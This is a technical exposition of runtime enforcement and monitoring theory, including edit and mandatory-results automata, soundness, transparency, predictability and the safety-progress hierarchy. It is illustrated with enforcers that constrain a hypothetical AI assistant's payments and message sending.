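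A delay can also prevent the event that the enforcer is waiting for, such as when the bank confirms only payments it has received. Without an enforcer, the run might have been "pay, confirm", but if the enforcer holds back the payment, the bank never confirms it and nothing takes effect. The transparency theorem still holds, because it compares the enforcer's output with a given sequence of proposed actions, and the sequence the enforcer received contained a payment but no confirmation. The theorem doesn't cover how the enforcer's delay affects what the target and the bank do next.

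Buffering therefore suits confirmations that don't depend on the payment, such as a manager's approval or a notice that the goods have arrived. It also works only before the payment passes its commit point, because the payment can't be held back after that.

Insertion also assumes that the enforcer can produce a genuine version of the action it inserts. In the formal model, an edit automaton could enforce the confirmation rule by inserting a `confirm` after each payment. The output would satisfy the formula, but the firm would have a forged confirmation and no evidence that the money had arrived. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that an enforcer may be unable to insert certain actions because it cannot produce the data they require, such as passwords and secret keys. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, build such limits into the theory by arranging actions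 in a lattice according to how much control the enforcer has over each.

### Automata that must return a result

Ligatti and Reddy's alternative is the *mandatory results automaton*, or MRA, which sits between the target and the system that carries out actions. The target sends it actions, and the system sends back results. For each action or result it receives, the MRA outputs one event, which is either an action for the system to carry out or a result for the target. Formally, an MRA is a tuple (E, Q, q₀, ∂), where E is the set of events, Q the set of states and q₀ the initial state. The transition function ∂ takes a state and an input event and returns a new state and an output event.

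Their example of an MRA that asks for confirmation before a shutdown has two states.

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not confirming | `shutdown` from the target | a confirmation window for the user | confirming |
| Confirming | "OK" from the user | `shutdown` to the system | not confirming |
| Confirming | "Cancel" from the user | an empty result to the target | not confirming |
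| Not confirming | anything else | the same event, unchanged | not confirming |

The firm could require a manager's approval for payments in the same way. The assistant proposes a payment and waits, the MRA forwards the request to the manager, and the assistant receives either the result of the payment or a refusal. The MRA never has to wait for the assistant's next action, because the manager's answer arrives through a separate channel.

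An MRA can also change results. In another of Ligatti and Reddy's examples, a program requests a list of files, and the MRA passes the request to the system, removes the hidden files from the result and returns the rest. An edit automaton can't express this because its runs contain only actions.

MRAs can enforce more than halting enforcers but less than edit automata. According to Ligatti and Reddy, an edit automaton gets its extra power by putting off decisions indefinitely, which they call "normally unrealistic". An MRA has to respond before the target continues. It could answer a payment request with the result "queued", keep the payment in its state and send it to the bank later. But "queued" is then part of the run, so the assistant has to be able to handle that answer, and a programmer can plan for the delay because it is part of the interface.

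With MRAs, a policy can also specify the correct response to each request, because a run records both what the enforcer receives and what it outputs. In the file-list example, a run violates the policy if it ends right after the program's request, and satisfies it if the enforcer then passes on the same request. Ligatti and Reddy therefore need no separate transparency condition. An enforcer is sound if every run it produces satisfies the policy, and complete if it can produce every run that satisfies it.

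Policies of this kind need not be safety properties, because an unacceptable prefix can become acceptable once the enforcer responds. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) likewise shows that enforcers that return a result for every action can enforce all safety policies and some nontrivial liveness policies.

Many real systems fall between the two models because they wait for the results of some actions but not others. An enforcer for such a system would have to detect when the target is waiting, and for which action. Ligatti and Reddy suggest that analyzing the target's code in advance might provide this information, but say it "could get complicated".

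### Two enforcers that edit the same run

With halting enforcers, the firm could run one for each rule and count on both rules holding. This is no longer true when enforcers edit, because one enforcer's edit may break another's rule. Suppose the log must list exactly the payments that the assistant made, so one enforcer inserts a log entry before each payment. Another drops any payment that would break the cap. If the logging enforcer runs first, it logs an oversized payment that the cap enforcer then drops, which leaves a false entry in the log. Running the cap enforcer first avoids this, because the oversized payment never reaches the logging enforcer, and both rules hold.

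Sometimes neither order works. Suppose the firm must add a 10 percent fee to every payment, and fees count toward the daily cap of 500 euros. One enforcer inserts the fee after each payment, and the other drops any payment or fee that would take the day's total above the cap. The assistant's first proposal of the day is `pay(460)`.

| Arrangement | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fee enforcer, then cap enforcer | `pay(460)` | the cap enforcer drops the fee of 46, so the fee rule is broken |
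| Cap enforcer, then fee enforcer | `pay(460)`, `fee(46)` | the total is 506, so the cap is broken |
| One enforcer for both rules | nothing | both rules hold |

Each enforcer works correctly alone, and some runs satisfy both rules, but the rules can be enforced together only if a single mechanism decides on the payment and its fee at the same time. In either chain, the enforcer closest to the outside world acts last, and nothing checks its edits against the other rule.

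Rules can also conflict so completely that no mechanism helps. In Ligatti and Reddy's example, one policy requires the first action to open file f, and another requires it to open a different file, f′. No run that contains any action can satisfy both. If each enforcer inserts its own file-opening action at the start, the last enforcer in the chain satisfies its own policy and breaks the other.

Polymer, a system Ligatti built with Bauer and Walker to secure Java programs, lets programmers control how they combine editing policies. When a program attempts a security-relevant action, Polymer calls a query method in the policy, which returns a suggestion to allow the action, run some other code before deciding, substitute a result, raise an exception or halt the program. Queries are not supposed to change the policy's state. Separate methods update that state when Polymer follows the suggestion.

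A higher-level policy can therefore query several others and compare their suggestions before anything happens. In the firm's case, if it queried the cap policy about a payment that another policy then rejected, the cap policy would not count that payment toward the day's total. Polymer's library includes a combinator that picks the most restrictive suggestion and another that gives one policy precedence, so that the second policy applies only to actions the first does not cover. The programmer still has to choose a combinator that suits the rules. For the payment and its fee, this means writing a policy that refuses the payment if the sum of the two would exceed the cap.

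## What counts as correct enforcement

An enforcer that can edit a run can usually enforce the same rule in several ways, so its developer needs a standard for choosing one and its reviewer for accepting it. Nearly all the literature uses soundness and transparency. Together they determine how the enforcer must treat runs that comply with the rule, but they allow almost any treatment of runs that break it.

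### Soundness and transparency as formulas

Write E(σ) for everything an enforcer E outputs when it receives the run σ, and P̂(σ) for "σ satisfies the property". Ligatti and colleagues call E an *effective* enforcer if two conditions hold for every run σ, finite or infinite:

- Soundness: P̂(E(σ)).
- Transparency: if P̂(σ), then E(σ) ≅ σ.

The symbol ≅ stands for an equivalence relation chosen for the system in question. If two runs σ and τ are equivalent (σ ≅ τ), the property P̂ must hold for both or for neither. The strictest choice is equality.

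The specification must also define which unfinished runs are acceptable, so Falcone and colleagues specify a property as a pair of sets, one of finite runs and one of infinite runs. If the finite set for the confirmation rule includes runs with an unconfirmed payment, the assistant may pay and then stop without any confirmation, and the enforcer still counts as sound.

Neither condition restricts timing. *Precise* enforcement also requires the enforcer to output each action of a compliant run as the program produces it. *Conservative* enforcement drops the transparency requirement. The table lists the standards from strictest to loosest, and an enforcer that meets one also meets all the standards below it.

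| Standard | Requirement for a compliant run σ | Treatment of "pay, confirm" |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | after i proposed actions, the output is the first i actions of σ | the payment must go out before the confirmation arrives |
| Effective, with equality | the complete output is σ | the enforcer may hold the payment and then release both |
| Effective, with ≅ | the complete output is equivalent to σ | the enforcer may also swap the two, if the firm treats both orders as equivalent |
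| Conservative | the output satisfies the property | the enforcer may output nothing |

Effective enforcement does not limit delay. An enforcer that holds a payment for a year and then releases it together with its confirmation is still transparent.

Soundness and transparency also assume that the input run is fixed, but the enforcer's actions can affect later inputs. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) therefore defines both standards using *losing prefixes*, after which no enforcer strategy can guarantee the requirement. A transparent enforcer then steps in only when the run would otherwise reach a losing prefix.

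### When too many runs count as equivalent

The choice of ≅ can make the transparency condition trivial. Suppose the firm declares all compliant runs equivalent. This is a valid equivalence relation, and it never groups a compliant run with a violating one, so it passes the test above. But an enforcer for the cap can now block every action and still satisfy the condition, because its output is always the empty run, which complies with the cap and so counts as equivalent to any other compliant run.

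The same relation makes the settling rule enforceable, although no edit automaton can enforce that rule while leaving compliant runs unchanged. The enforcer puts the assistant in supervised mode at the first action and keeps it there. If the assistant would have settled after ten actions in normal mode, the output is a different compliant run, but the difference doesn't matter under the relation. In effect, the firm is calling conservative enforcement effective enforcement.

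A claim that a property is enforceable therefore means little unless one knows which equivalence relation it relies on. One can test the relation by taking two runs that it treats as equivalent and asking the people who depend on the system whether they would accept either in place of the other. The firm's suppliers might accept a change in the order of two payments, but they would object if a day without payments replaced a day with twenty.

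### The gap that Bielova and Massacci found

Bielova and Massacci found the problem with bad runs while working on what they had expected to be an exercise. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker had published a hand-drawn edit automaton for their apple market, along with a general theorem on how to build an edit automaton for a property. Bielova and Massacci tried and failed to use the theorem to prove that the hand-drawn automaton enforces the market policy. The automaton they built by following the theorem's proof gave different outputs from the hand-drawn one.

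Suppose a customer takes one apple, browses instead of paying, then pays for two apples and takes two. The policy prohibits this because the customer never paid for the first apple.

| Basis for the output | Output for "take(1), browse, pay(2), take(2)" |
|---|---|
| The policy's English description, as Bielova and Massacci read it | warn, browse, pay(2), take(2) |
| The hand-drawn automaton | warn, take(2), pay(2) |
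| The automaton built from the proof | nothing |

They nevertheless classify both automata as effective enforcers of the policy. The automaton built from the proof can only output the longest compliant prefix of a bad run, which here is empty. The hand-drawn one replaces the bad part with a warning and continues, though it also drops the browsing.

The trouble was partly that the policy existed only in English. To compare the automata, Bielova and Massacci had to write out the expected output for fifteen runs, and some cases were still unclear. For example, if a customer pays for one apple, browses, pays for two and takes two, the description doesn't specify whether the enforcer should keep the first payment open for a later apple or discard it.

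*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) criticizes most approaches for using the same automaton as both specification and enforcer. Whoever writes the rule must then also work out where to drop and insert actions, and a reviewer has no separate specification to check the enforcer against. Cassar instead proposes writing the property as a logical formula and generating the enforcer from it.

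### Three enforcers on one bad day

Suppose the firm requires a separate confirmation for each payment by the end of the day. The confirmations are approvals from a manager, so holding a payment back does not prevent its confirmation, and the enforcer receives a signal when the day ends. One day it receives

pay 1, confirm 1, pay 2, pay 3, confirm 3

and the manager never approves payment 2. Here are three ways to handle this.

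| Enforcer | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | holds everything until the day ends, then releases all of it or none | nothing |
| Prefix | releases what it holds whenever every payment so far has its confirmation | pay 1, confirm 1 |
| Skipping | holds everything until the day ends, removes the unconfirmed payments and releases the rest | pay 1, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 3 |

All three enforcers are sound, because they never let an unconfirmed payment out. They are also transparent, because when the manager approves every payment in a day, they output the whole day in its original order. But only the skipping enforcer pays the supplier waiting for payment 3. An enforcer could even respond to every bad day by paying its own developer and still be sound and transparent, as long as it also supplied a confirmation.

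The batch enforcer depends on the end-of-day signal. Without that signal, the assistant might stop after "pay 1, confirm 1", which is a compliant run. An enforcer that must reproduce compliant runs exactly has to output both actions by that point, and it cannot take them back if the run later violates the requirement. So without a signal, every such enforcer outputs at least the longest compliant prefix of a bad run, and two of them can differ only in what they output after it.

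### Predictability

In *Predictability of Enforcement*, Bielova and Massacci (2011) proposed a third standard, which they summarize as "no surprises on bad input". They model it on continuity in calculus, where a small change in a function's argument produces only a small change in its value. If an assistant makes one mistake in an otherwise compliant day, the enforcement mechanism should produce roughly the output it would have produced without the mistake.

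Applying this to runs requires a distance between them. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) describes the criterion in terms of edit distance. Let d(σ, τ) be the smallest number of single actions that one has to insert or delete to turn σ into τ. The textbook definition of continuity is too weak with this distance. It asks only for some δ > 0 such that inputs closer than δ give close outputs, and with δ = ½ the only input that close is the identical run, so every enforcer passes. A useful definition has to fix the sizes. One such version calls E *predictable within b for k changes* if, for every compliant run g and every run σ,

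d(σ, g) ≤ k ⇒ d(E(σ), E(g)) ≤ b.

If compliant runs come out unchanged, E(g) is simply g.

The bad day above is one change away from two compliant days. Deleting pay 2 gives g₁, which has four actions. Inserting confirm 2 right after pay 2 gives g₂, which has six.

| Enforcer | Length of output | Distance from g₁ | Distance from g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Prefix | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Skipping | 4 | 0 | 2 |

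The gap widens on longer days. If a hundred approved payments follow the unapproved one, the prefix enforcer loses all hundred and their confirmations, so its output differs by 200 actions from the day without the mistake. The batch enforcer loses at least as much. Neither enforcer has a bound b that holds for days of every length.

The skipping enforcer does have such a bound, 2k, provided that no two payments share a number. Suppose σ is k changes away from a compliant day g. Each unconfirmed payment in σ accounts for at least one of those changes, because either the payment was inserted or its confirmation is missing. The enforcer therefore removes at most k payments, so its output is at most k changes from σ and at most 2k from g.

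Skipping works less well for the cap. Suppose pay(500) is inserted at the start of a compliant day of 500 one-euro payments. An enforcer that drops any payment that would break the cap lets the large payment through and drops the other 500, so a single change moves the output by 501. This can happen because all payments share the cap, while each confirmation belongs to a single payment, so one unexpected payment can block many legitimate ones. The firm can restore a bound by setting a minimum payment. With a minimum of 50 euros, a compliant day has at most ten payments, and one change moves the output by at most 11.

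Predictability limits how much an enforcer changes but does not ensure that the changes are sensible. If the skipping enforcer also removed one approved payment and its confirmation from every bad day, its bound would rise by only 2. Edit distance also gives a lost file read the same weight as a lost payment of 450 euros. Anyone who cares about such differences has to specify which repairs the enforcer should make.

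### Specifying the repair

The simplest way to specify the repair is to fix a single output for each violating run. Falcone and colleagues' definition of enforcement does this by requiring the enforcer to output the run's longest correct prefix, or nothing if it has none. All enforcers that meet this definition give the same output for a given run, and none can invent actions. Such an enforcer is also easy to build from a finite automaton with some states marked as accepting, using an algorithm by Bielova and Massacci. The resulting enforcer buffers actions between accepting states.

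This standard is wasteful because everything after one unconfirmed payment is lost, which Bielova and Massacci call "amputation". It also can't apply to every property, since an infinite bad run may have no longest correct prefix. For example, suppose a finite run satisfies the settling rule if it ends in supervised mode. A run that switches between the modes forever violates the rule, but it has no longest correct prefix because it keeps returning to supervised mode.

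Dropping only the faulty transaction preserves the work that follows it. Bielova (2012), in *A theory of constructive and predictable runtime enforcement mechanisms*, studies policies whose compliant runs consist of repeated legal iterations, and constructs an enforcer that removes illegal iterations. Her main case study is a business process at a medical organization, where she discussed the approach with the staff involved. For the firm, an iteration is a payment with its confirmation, and removing the illegal iterations gives the skipping enforcer's output. How well this works depends on how the run is divided into iterations. If payment 3 settles a balance that payment 2 was meant to reduce, removing payment 2 leaves payment 3 with the wrong amount.

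*Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement* also extends transparency to systems that violate the requirement. Its *eventual transparency* requires the enforcer to stop interfering once the system's remaining behavior satisfies what remains of the requirement. An enforcer meets this standard if it drops one oversized payment and lets through the rest of the day's payments, which now fit within the cap, but not if it blocks the assistant until midnight.

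Raphaël Khoury and Nadia Tawbi's *corrective enforcement* gives the enforcer more choice but limits that choice with a preference order over runs. Here σ ⊑ τ means that τ keeps at least as much of what the firm values as σ does. For every run σ, compliant or not, the enforcer must satisfy both P̂(E(σ)) and σ ⊑ E(σ). This order can constrain repairs because, unlike the equivalence relation in transparency, it can relate a violating run to a compliant one.

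The firm might say that σ ⊑ τ if τ contains every confirmed payment in σ, along with its confirmation. This excludes the batch and prefix enforcers on the bad day, because both lose payment 3. But it allows an enforcer to forge the missing confirmation 2, so the firm should add that τ may contain only actions from σ. It should also require τ to keep actions such as file reads, or the enforcer could drop them even on a good day. An order can also demand too much. If the firm required E(σ) to keep every payment the assistant proposes, no output for an overspent day could satisfy both the order and the cap.

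An enforcer may have several valid outputs to choose from. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury write in *A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces* that earlier work had not addressed how to choose the best one. They propose an enforcer that compares the possible corrections and selects the optimal one. Taleb (2023) describes a three-stage pipeline that generates candidate runs, filters out those that violate the policy, and ranks the rest. Because the stages are separate, a developer can change the ranking without changing the policy.

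To see what ranking adds, suppose the assistant proposes pay(400) and then three payments of 150 euros. If the enforcer may only drop payments, there are 16 candidates, of which nine stay within the cap of 500 euros. If the best candidate is the one that leaves the fewest invoices unpaid, it drops only the large payment. But if paying late incurs a fee of 60 euros for the large invoice and 5 euros for each small one, the best candidate keeps only the large payment and incurs 15 euros in fees. An enforcer that drops payments as they arrive keeps the large one in both cases, because it decides before it sees the others.

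Better choices therefore require waiting, and the computation can grow quickly, since an enforcer that simply lists every candidate has 2ⁿ of them for n payments. The firm also has to supply costs it is willing to defend, including a cost for delay where timing matters.

One can also compare whole enforcers instead of individual outputs. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement* calls an enforcer optimal if it makes the fewest modifications among adequate enforcers with the same or fewer powers. The restriction matters because an enforcer that can insert actions may be able to make a smaller repair than one that can only drop them. The paper also discusses *shields*, enforcers that correct a reactive system's outputs and must deviate from them as little as possible, a requirement it loosely likens to transparency. Counting modifications doesn't require anyone to decide how bad a lost payment is,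 but like edit distance, it has the weakness of treating every modification as equal.

### A checklist for accepting an enforcer

A reviewer can test whether an enforcer meets most of these standards without reading the proofs behind them. The property and the expected repairs should be written down before testing begins, because otherwise the reviewer may be tempted to accept whatever the enforcer does.

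| What to check | How to check it | Reason to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Ask for a definition of the property separate from the enforcer's code, and apply it to several unfinished runs. | Two readers classify the same run differently. |
| Soundness | Stop the target after each action in turn and examine the total output so far. | Any of these outputs violates the property. |
| Equivalence | Show users pairs of runs that the relation treats as equivalent. | Users would not accept one run in place of the other. |
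| Transparency | Feed in varied compliant runs, including long ones with overlapping transactions. | The output is not equivalent to the input. |
| Delay | Measure how long compliant actions wait before they take effect. | The wait is longer than the system or its users can tolerate. |
| Repair | Have the rule's owner write the expected outputs for a set of bad runs, then compare. | The enforcer's output differs and the owner does not accept it. |
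| Predictability | Insert one forbidden action early in a compliant run, count how many other actions are lost or altered, and repeat with a run twice as long. | The damage keeps growing with the length of the run, and the owner has not agreed to this. |
| Inserted actions | List every action that the enforcer can output without the target having proposed it. | The enforcer cannot produce a genuine version of one of them. |
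| Choice among repairs | Ask for the preference order or costs, and try them on a run with several possible repairs. | The ranking favors a repair that the owner would refuse, or some run has no permitted repair. |

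## Sorting requirements into enforceable and monitorable

The confirmation rule and the settling rule are both liveness properties, but an enforcer that can hold actions back can enforce only the confirmation rule. Splitting properties into safety and liveness is therefore too coarse to determine what an enforcer can do. The *safety–progress hierarchy*, which Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli introduced around 1990, makes finer distinctions, classifying a property by how many prefixes of a compliant run must be acceptable.

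### Six classes of properties

Placing a property in the hierarchy starts with choosing which finite runs are acceptable. An infinite run complies if enough of its prefixes are acceptable, and the property's class depends on how many must be.

| Class | Prefixes that must be acceptable | Example | Acceptable prefixes in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | the no-send rule | those with no message after a secret read |
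| Guarantee | at least one | a confirmation eventually arrives | those that contain a confirmation |
| Response | infinitely many | the confirmation rule | those in which a confirmation has followed every payment |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | the settling rule | those that end in supervised mode |

Two larger classes combine these. An *obligation* property joins finitely many safety and guarantee properties with "and" and "or", as in "either the assistant never pays anyone, or a confirmation eventually arrives". A *reactivity* property combines response and persistence properties in the same way. For example, "if the assistant asks for approval infinitely often, the manager answers infinitely often" holds if the assistant asks only finitely often (a persistence property) or the manager answers infinitely often (a response property). Reactivity includes every property that linear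 temporal logic can express.

Every safety or guarantee property is also an obligation property, and every obligation property is both a response property and a persistence property. For example, if a run must contain a confirmation, then once one prefix contains it, every longer prefix does too. Having one acceptable prefix is therefore equivalent to having infinitely many, which is the response condition, and to having all but finitely many, which is the persistence condition.

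The argument against edit automata also shows that the settling rule is not a response property, whichever prefixes count as acceptable. Each time the assistant completes an acceptable prefix in supervised mode, it can take one action in normal mode and then return to supervised mode. The resulting run has infinitely many acceptable prefixes, but the assistant never settles.

Manna and Pnueli classified only infinite runs. Falcone and colleagues extended the hierarchy to finite runs, which comply only if they are themselves acceptable.

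### Enforceable means response

Falcone and colleagues' standard, under which an enforcer cuts a violating run down to its longest acceptable prefix, works only if that prefix exists. They therefore call a property enforceable if, for every infinite run σ,

¬P̂(σ) ⇒ the set {τ : τ is a finite prefix of σ and P̂(τ)} is finite.

This condition is weaker than requiring a bad prefix. Under the confirmation rule, a run of "pay" followed by endless reads has no bad prefix, but it meets the condition because its only acceptable prefix is the empty run.

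Falcone and colleagues prove that the enforceable properties are exactly the response properties. The definitions imply that every response property is enforceable. If a run violates a response property, only finitely many of its prefixes are acceptable, so the enforcer can output the longest one, or nothing if there are none.

For the other direction, suppose an enforcer meets the standard for some property. Then every violating infinite run has only finitely many acceptable prefixes. A compliant infinite run must have infinitely many, because the enforcer must release the whole run piece by piece, and its output must be acceptable after each release in case the target stops there. So an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are acceptable, which is the definition of a response property.

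The result agrees with what Ligatti, Bauer and Walker found for edit automata, except that their heartbeat example does not arise here because it requires an enforcer that outputs actions the program hasn't proposed. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, in *On the Expressiveness of some Runtime Validation Techniques*, describe response as the upper bound for any enforcer that meets this standard with finitely many control states and unlimited memory for held actions. The class shrinks to the safety properties if the enforcer must decide on each action immediately, as Ray shows for gates, and it shrinks further if the enforcer can't stop some actions.

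### What classical monitorability covers

A property is monitorable in the classical sense if every prefix has a finite continuation after which the property is either permanently satisfied or permanently violated. All safety properties are monitorable. After any prefix, either some continuation leads to a bad prefix, or no continuation can violate the property and the prefix is already good. The same argument, with satisfaction and violation exchanged, shows that guarantee properties are monitorable.

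Combining monitorable properties with "and", "or" and "not" yields only monitorable properties. To settle "X and Y" after some prefix, one can extend the prefix until it settles X, then further until it settles Y. The verdict on X is final, so the longer prefix settles both. A prefix that settles X also settles "not X", with the opposite verdict. Every obligation property is therefore monitorable. This improved on an earlier result by Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart, which covered only safety and guarantee properties. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) use the same closure argument and place the monitorable formulas strictly between these two classes and all of linear temporal logic.

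Classical monitorability includes some, but not all, of the response properties that are not obligation properties. Falcone and colleagues give an example of one it includes: every request must be acknowledged, and nobody may send two requests in a row without an acknowledgment. For the firm, this would mean that every payment is eventually confirmed and that the assistant never makes a second payment while one is unconfirmed. This property is monitorable because, after any prefix, the assistant could still make two payments in a row, which would violate it permanently. Without the ban on a second payment, only the confirmation rule remains, which no monitor can settle.

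The negation of an enforceable requirement is not always enforceable. The negation of a response property is a persistence property, and Falcone and colleagues show that a persistence property is enforceable only if it is also a response property. The negation of the firm's stricter payment rule is therefore monitorable but not enforceable. Nobody would want to enforce that negation, but some more natural requirements are also monitorable but not enforceable.

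### One requirement for each combination

In the table below, *a* stands for an action in supervised mode and *b* for an action in normal mode, so "eventually always *a*" is the settling rule.

| | Monitorable | Not monitorable |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforceable** | No send after a secret read | Every request is eventually acknowledged |
| **Not enforceable** | Eventually always *a*, or an abort occurs | Eventually always *a* |

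"No send after a secret read" is a safety property. An enforcer can block the send, and a monitor can report a violation if the send goes through.

"Every request is eventually acknowledged" has the same form as the confirmation rule, so an enforcer that can hold requests back can enforce it, but a monitor can never give a final verdict.

"Eventually always *a*, or an abort occurs" is monitorable because an abort after any prefix would permanently satisfy it. But it isn't enforceable. Suppose a finite run is acceptable if it contains an abort or ends with *a*. The infinite run *a b a b* ... violates the requirement because it contains no abort and never settles. Yet its prefix is acceptable after every *a*, so it has no longest acceptable prefix. Choosing other acceptable prefixes doesn't help, because the argument about the settling rule also applies to runs without an abort.

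An enforcer that can insert actions could output an abort at the first *b*. The output would then always satisfy the requirement, but the enforcer would alter the compliant run that starts with *b* and continues with *a* forever. A monitor isn't much help either, because it can report that an abort has satisfied the requirement but can never report a violation, since an abort may still come. The requirement passes the test for monitorability even though a monitor can report only the abort, which the firm would probably notice anyway.

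"Eventually always *a*" on its own has no good or bad prefixes, so a monitor can never reach a verdict. The run *a b a b* again shows that no enforcer can exist for it.

Falcone and colleagues describe a requirement that is monitorable but not enforceable. From some point on, a server must grant every request it receives. A server that alternates between denying and granting requests forever violates this requirement, even though the run so far is acceptable after every grant. The requirement is monitorable because its full version also includes rules about the order of requests and answers, and breaking those rules violates it permanently.

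### Why the two sets differ

The acknowledgment rule is enforceable but not monitorable because a monitor's final verdict must hold for every possible future, while an enforcer only has to keep its own output acceptable. The enforcer can do that without information about future events.

Monitorability requires every prefix to have some continuation that would settle whether the run meets the requirement, even if the actual run never takes it. For a requirement to be enforceable, every violating run must have either a last acceptable prefix or no acceptable prefix. A requirement can therefore be monitorable because an abort is always possible, but to be enforceable it must also satisfy this condition on runs in which no abort occurs.

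Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a prefix *definitive* if every infinite continuation of it gives the same answer. They use "undecided" to mean that the prefix does not determine an answer yet, not as a third truth value. A monitor therefore can't always compute its verdict on a compound requirement from its verdicts on the parts. For example, before a run begins, a monitor is undecided about each half of "a payment eventually occurs, or some other action eventually occurs", but the whole is already certain because every infinite run has a first action. For "a payment eventually occurs, or a confirmation eventually occurs", the monitor is undecided about each half and about the whole. A firm that runs a separate monitor for each part and combines their verdicts may therefore miss an answer that a single monitor would give.

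Even when a rule is both monitorable and enforceable, the monitor and the enforcer may have to keep different records. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which deals with AI agents, distinguishes the actions an agent attempts from those that take effect. Suppose the firm's assistant reads a secret file and then attempts to send a message, which an enforcer blocks. A monitor that reads attempts now reports a permanent violation. If the enforcer relied on that verdict, it would block every later action, including harmless payments. Resetting the monitor after the blocked attempt would erase its record of the secret read and let the next message through. The enforcer should instead check each new action against the history of actions that took effect, which includes the secret read but not the blocked message.

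An enforcer must also decide before it releases an action, whereas a monitor may report a violation late. Suppose the assistant must not send out any program that eventually halts. A monitor could run each program after the assistant sends it and report a violation if the program halts. An enforcer would have to determine beforehand whether the program will halt, and no algorithm can do this for every program. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) proves more generally that if an algorithm can list the bad prefixes of a safety property but cannot decide whether a given prefix is bad, testing can refute the property but no mechanism can enforce it. The two-by-two table covers only requirements without this problem, which include all those that a finite automaton can express.

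### A test on an automaton

If a requirement is given as a finite automaton, examining the automaton's states shows whether the requirement is enforceable and whether it is monitorable. Falcone and colleagues use *Streett automata*, which have exactly one next state for each state and action. The simplest kind has one pair of state sets, R (recurrent) and P (persistent). It accepts an infinite run if the run visits R infinitely often or eventually stays in P forever. It accepts a finite run if the run ends in an acceptable state, meaning one in R or P.

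A *loop* is a set of states that a run can keep cycling through forever. The automaton rejects a run that ends up in a loop with no R state and at least one state outside P. The requirement is enforceable if no such rejecting loop passes through an acceptable state, because every violating run then eventually stops visiting acceptable states and so has only finitely many acceptable prefixes. If a rejecting loop does pass through an acceptable state, a run can cycle through that loop forever, violating the requirement while repeatedly returning to an acceptable state.

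With one pair, the search takes four steps.

1. Delete every state that the automaton cannot reach from its initial state.
2. Delete every R state, because no rejecting loop contains one.
3. Divide the remaining states into the largest possible groups in which every state can reach every other without leaving the group.
4. Look for a group that contains both a P state and a state outside P. If there is one, the requirement is not enforceable. Otherwise it is.

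A requirement is monitorable if its automaton can reach a *settled* state from every reachable state. A state is settled if it and all states reachable from it are acceptable, or if they are all unacceptable. The table applies the enforceability and monitorability tests to the four requirements.

| Requirement | States | R | P | Settled state always reachable? | Rejecting loop through an acceptable state? |
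|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No send after a secret read | unread, read, violated | none | unread, read | yes, violated | no |
| Every request is eventually acknowledged | clear, waiting | clear | none | no | no |
| Eventually always *a*, or an abort | supervised, normal, aborted | none | supervised, aborted | yes, aborted | yes, supervised and normal |
| Eventually always *a* | supervised, normal | none | supervised | no | yes, supervised and normal |

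The automaton also gives another proof that enforceable properties are response properties. If the enforceability test succeeds, we can move every P state into R, leaving P empty. Accepted runs visit the new R infinitely often, because they either visited the old R infinitely often or eventually stay in the old P. Rejected runs eventually avoid every acceptable state, including those in the new R. The automaton therefore accepts the same runs as before, and an automaton with an empty P always defines a response property.

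Some requirements need several pairs (R₁, P₁), …, (Rₘ, Pₘ), and a run must then satisfy the condition for every pair. Falcone and colleagues state their criterion for this general case. For a loop s, let

Iₛ = {i : s ∩ Rᵢ = ∅ and s ⊄ Pᵢ}

be the set of pairs that reject it. The criterion requires that, whenever Iₛ is not empty, s ∩ Pᵢ = ∅ for some i in Iₛ. With one pair, this is the loop test. With several, it is sufficient for the loop test but not necessary, although the paper presents it as an exact match for the definition of enforceability.

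A small automaton for "a confirmation eventually arrives" is a counterexample. It has two waiting states, one for each mode, and a state "confirmed" that it never leaves. P₁ contains the normal waiting state and "confirmed", P₂ contains the supervised waiting state and "confirmed", and R₁ and R₂ are empty. Both pairs reject the loop between the waiting states, but each P set contains one of those states, so the automaton fails the criterion. But the requirement is enforceable, because an enforcer can hold everything back until the confirmation arrives. The loop test gives the right answer if "acceptable" means belonging to Rᵢ or Pᵢ for *every* i, because neither waiting state meets that condition.

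With several pairs, the designer must also check that every accepting loop contains an acceptable state. Suppose the assistant must read infinitely often and send infinitely often, and the automaton remembers only the last action. R₁ contains the state after a read and R₂ the state after a send, so no state is acceptable for both pairs, and an enforcer would hold back even a compliant run forever. The designer can fix this by giving the automaton more memory and counting a run as acceptable each time the assistant has done both since the last acceptable point.

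### Adding provisional verdicts

Final verdicts often give the user very little information. For example, the obligation property "either the assistant never pays anyone, or a confirmation eventually arrives" holds for a run that stops after a single `read` but not for one that stops after a single `pay`. A monitor with the verdicts "satisfied", "violated" and "undecided" outputs "undecided" in both cases.

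Falcone and colleagues therefore consider four verdicts, splitting "undecided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated". In an automaton with one pair, each verdict corresponds to a type of state, and they use the same types to build an enforcer.

| State | Monitor's verdict | Enforcer's operation |
|---|---|---|
| acceptable, and so is every state reachable from it | satisfied for good | release everything and switch off |
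| acceptable, but the run can still reach an unacceptable state | currently satisfied | release the held actions and the new one |
| unacceptable, but the run can still reach an acceptable state | currently violated | hold the new action |
| unacceptable, and so is every state reachable from it | violated for good | halt |

Adding the two provisional verdicts doesn't change which properties are monitorable in the classical sense, because that definition counts only final verdicts. Falcone and colleagues propose a definition that does depend on the choice of verdicts, where a property is monitorable with a given set of verdicts if the monitor never gives the same verdict to an acceptable finite run and an unacceptable one.

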